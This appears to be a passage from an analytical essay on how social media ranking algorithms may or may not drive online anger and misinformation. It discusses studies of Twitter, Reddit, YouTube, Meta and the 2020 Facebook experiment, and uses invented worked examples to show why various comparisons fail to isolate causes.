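No feed ranks speeches in Congress, but *The Rise of Anger* finds that anger in them has also risen sharply in the last decade, to the highest level in a century and a half. Twitter's ranking is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, since members who hope a clip will spread online have a reason to speak angrily on the floor.

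Algan and colleagues report that politicians' anger also follows shifts in political power, while citizens' anger rose and did not fall back. Losing an election explains the cycles in politicians' anger better than a constant reward for anger would. Individual events also matter. In their July 2025 draft, they found that emotional posts by both parties' official accounts surged from June 2024, around the first debate between Trump and Joe Biden. A feed may have become angrier that summer simply because of what the parties were posting.

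The 60% retweet advantage also has two possible explanations. Readers may be more willing to share angry tweets, or X may show those tweets to more people, since, as Stafford notes, people can only share what they see. Suppose X shows an angry tweet to 1,600 people and a neutral one to 1,000, and 1% of each audience retweets it. The angry tweet gets 16 retweets and the neutral one gets 10, a 60% difference, although readers were equally willing to share both. Comparing retweets per view would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the person posting the angry tweet is rewarded with more retweets.

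### Negativity without a recommender's help

Conversations can also turn negative for reasons unrelated to engagement ranking. Mao, Leong and colleagues analysed 2.05 billion comments from 2,150 Reddit communities and found that comments became more negative over time, both within a thread and over a community's history. They propose that people want to say something new, and that there are more ways to be negative than positive. In Boles (2026), *Does vitriol make you feel special?*, their co-author Joshua Conrad Jackson gives the example of a film discussion where the top comment is "I liked it", which leaves the next person little to add except a complaint.

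In an experiment, people prompted to be unique posted more negative comments than people prompted to conform. This is the best evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on how Reddit sorts content. Boles also reports that threads became more negative the more positively they started, but this is weaker evidence because regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Reddit also ranks comments, using votes to help decide which ones people see first.

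If Mao and colleagues are right, a platform's older communities would become more negative even if it switched to chronological order. A researcher who tracked such a feed for years would record a real change that the recommender hadn't caused.

### Why a chronological feed can't detect this

Chronological and ranked feeds draw on the same posts, so a change in what people post affects both. On a hypothetical platform, 10% of posts are angry and ranking always multiplies the angry share by 1.3. Over several years, bad news adds 4 percentage points to the angry share of posts, and creators who have learned that anger gets attention add another 6.

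| Angry share | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 13% | 26% | 13 points |
| Chronological feed on the same platform | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Feed on a platform that never ranked posts | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

The angry share rose by 13 points. Without ranking, it would have risen by 4, so ranking was responsible for 9. Subtracting the chronological feed's change gives a net drift of only 3 points, because it also removes the 6 points that ranking added through creators.

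Randomly assigning users to feeds doesn't solve this problem. If a platform gives a few thousand people a chronological feed, creators won't notice and will keep posting for the majority, whose feeds are still ranked. Clementson makes the related point that experiments can be correct in finding little short-term effect on attitudes even if ranking gradually damages the supply of information for everyone.

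Researchers also can't use the 1% of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline to find out whether the reward for angry posts makes creators angrier. Most of these users' followers read a ranked timeline, so their angry posts earned about the same reward as anyone else's. A better experiment would randomise creators instead of readers, and distribute some creators' posts for several months without regard to predicted likes and replies. If those creators became less angry than the others, the reward must have been part of the cause. They might also post less often or leave, so researchers would have to track that.

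### When the platform changes its rules

A policy change can quickly alter what platforms recommend to millions of accounts. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to show less of what it calls borderline content and harmful misinformation. Chen and colleagues report that YouTube claimed watch time fell by 50% from recommendations of such content and by 70% from "non-subscribed recommendations". They note that nobody had independently checked these figures against data on people's behaviour.

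The 70% cut applies only to "non-subscribed" recommendations, so the total falls by less. Suppose people watch 100 hours of borderline videos through recommendations, 60 of them from channels they subscribe to. A 70% cut to the other 40 hours removes 28 hours, or 28% of the total. The drop would be smallest for the most committed viewers, who get the largest share of these videos from channels they subscribe to.

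The change also limits what later studies can show. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing whether the old recommender was more radicalising would require recreating YouTube as it was before 2019, which outsiders can't do. The moderate recommendations they found are therefore compatible with earlier claims that YouTube led people to extremes.

Meta first limited political content, then reversed that policy. Facebook began reducing political content in its main feed in 2021. In February 2024, Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user opted in. In January 2025, Meta said it would bring political content back, based on each person's interests.

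Despite the limit, the Instagram sock puppet that Bekavac and Mayer ran in the second half of 2024 still received many political posts. Its settings may have allowed them, so the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary user would see.

Comparing feeds from December 2024 and February 2025 would not isolate the effect of the reversal, because Trump returned to the presidency that January. On Instagram, posts from followed accounts can serve as a partial control, because the 2024 limit applied only to recommended posts from other accounts. In an invented example, the political share rises from 5% to 12% among recommended posts and from 20% to 23% among posts from followed accounts. If the news raised both shares by the same number of points, it accounts for 3 points of the 7-point rise in recommended posts, and the policy accounts for the other 4. That is a strong assumption, because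 a big story could easily double both shares instead, which would add more points to the larger one.

X's change to the weight of replies in July 2026 creates the same difficulty. Any study of ragebait that spans that month has to separate the effect of the new weight from the effect of the summer's news.

### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiment

Random assignment rules out many of these problems, but a policy change can still make an experiment's results misleading. In Guess and colleagues' three-month Facebook experiment around the 2020 presidential election, people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept Facebook's usual ranking. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

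After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that these changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which served as the experiment's control group. They object that the experiment therefore did not use Facebook's usual ranking as its control.

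Invented numbers show how this could reverse a conclusion:

| Share of posts from untrustworthy sources | Usual ranking | Emergency ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 6% | 3% |
| Chronological feed | 5% | 5% |
| Apparent effect of switching to chronological | −1 point | +2 points |

Under the usual ranking, switching to a chronological feed would reduce exposure. During the emergency, switching would increase it, even though the chronological feed hasn't changed. An experiment that covered both periods would measure some average of the two effects.

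The experiment is still valid despite this objection, because both groups lived through the same election and the difference between their feeds was real at the time. But the result is harder to apply to ordinary months, when Facebook used different rules. The emergency measures may also have affected the chronological feed. If fewer people saw a false story, fewer would have shared it with their friends, so the effect of the measures could be larger than the gap between the two feeds suggests.

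Splitting the results at the dates of the emergency changes would help separate their effect from that of the ordinary ranking. If the gap between the feeds already existed in October, the ordinary ranking was at least partly responsible. The emergency measures are the more likely cause if the gap appeared only in November, although the election itself could also have changed how ranking affected the mix of posts. To rule that out, Facebook would have had to keep a random group of users on the old ranking, knowingly showing them more false claims about the election.

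### Matching causes to comparisons

Only a platform, or outsiders with its cooperation, can make most of the comparisons below. The exceptions are the first, second and fourth, which need only bots or public posts.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The user's current choices | A bot that continues a real person's history and a bot with the same history that follows recommendations |
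| What the recommender has learned from the account | Accounts with different histories that open the same videos at the same time |
| New follows prompted by ranking | The current chronological feed and one rebuilt from the accounts the user followed on the first day |
| Different people posting | The trend within the same authors' posts and the trend in all posts |
| Creators responding to rewards | Randomly chosen creators whose posts get no boost from predicted engagement and creators whose posts still do |
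| News events | Similar accounts of the same age in places with and without the event, such as a state election |
| Platform policy | Randomly chosen users who get the new rules now and users who get them several months later |
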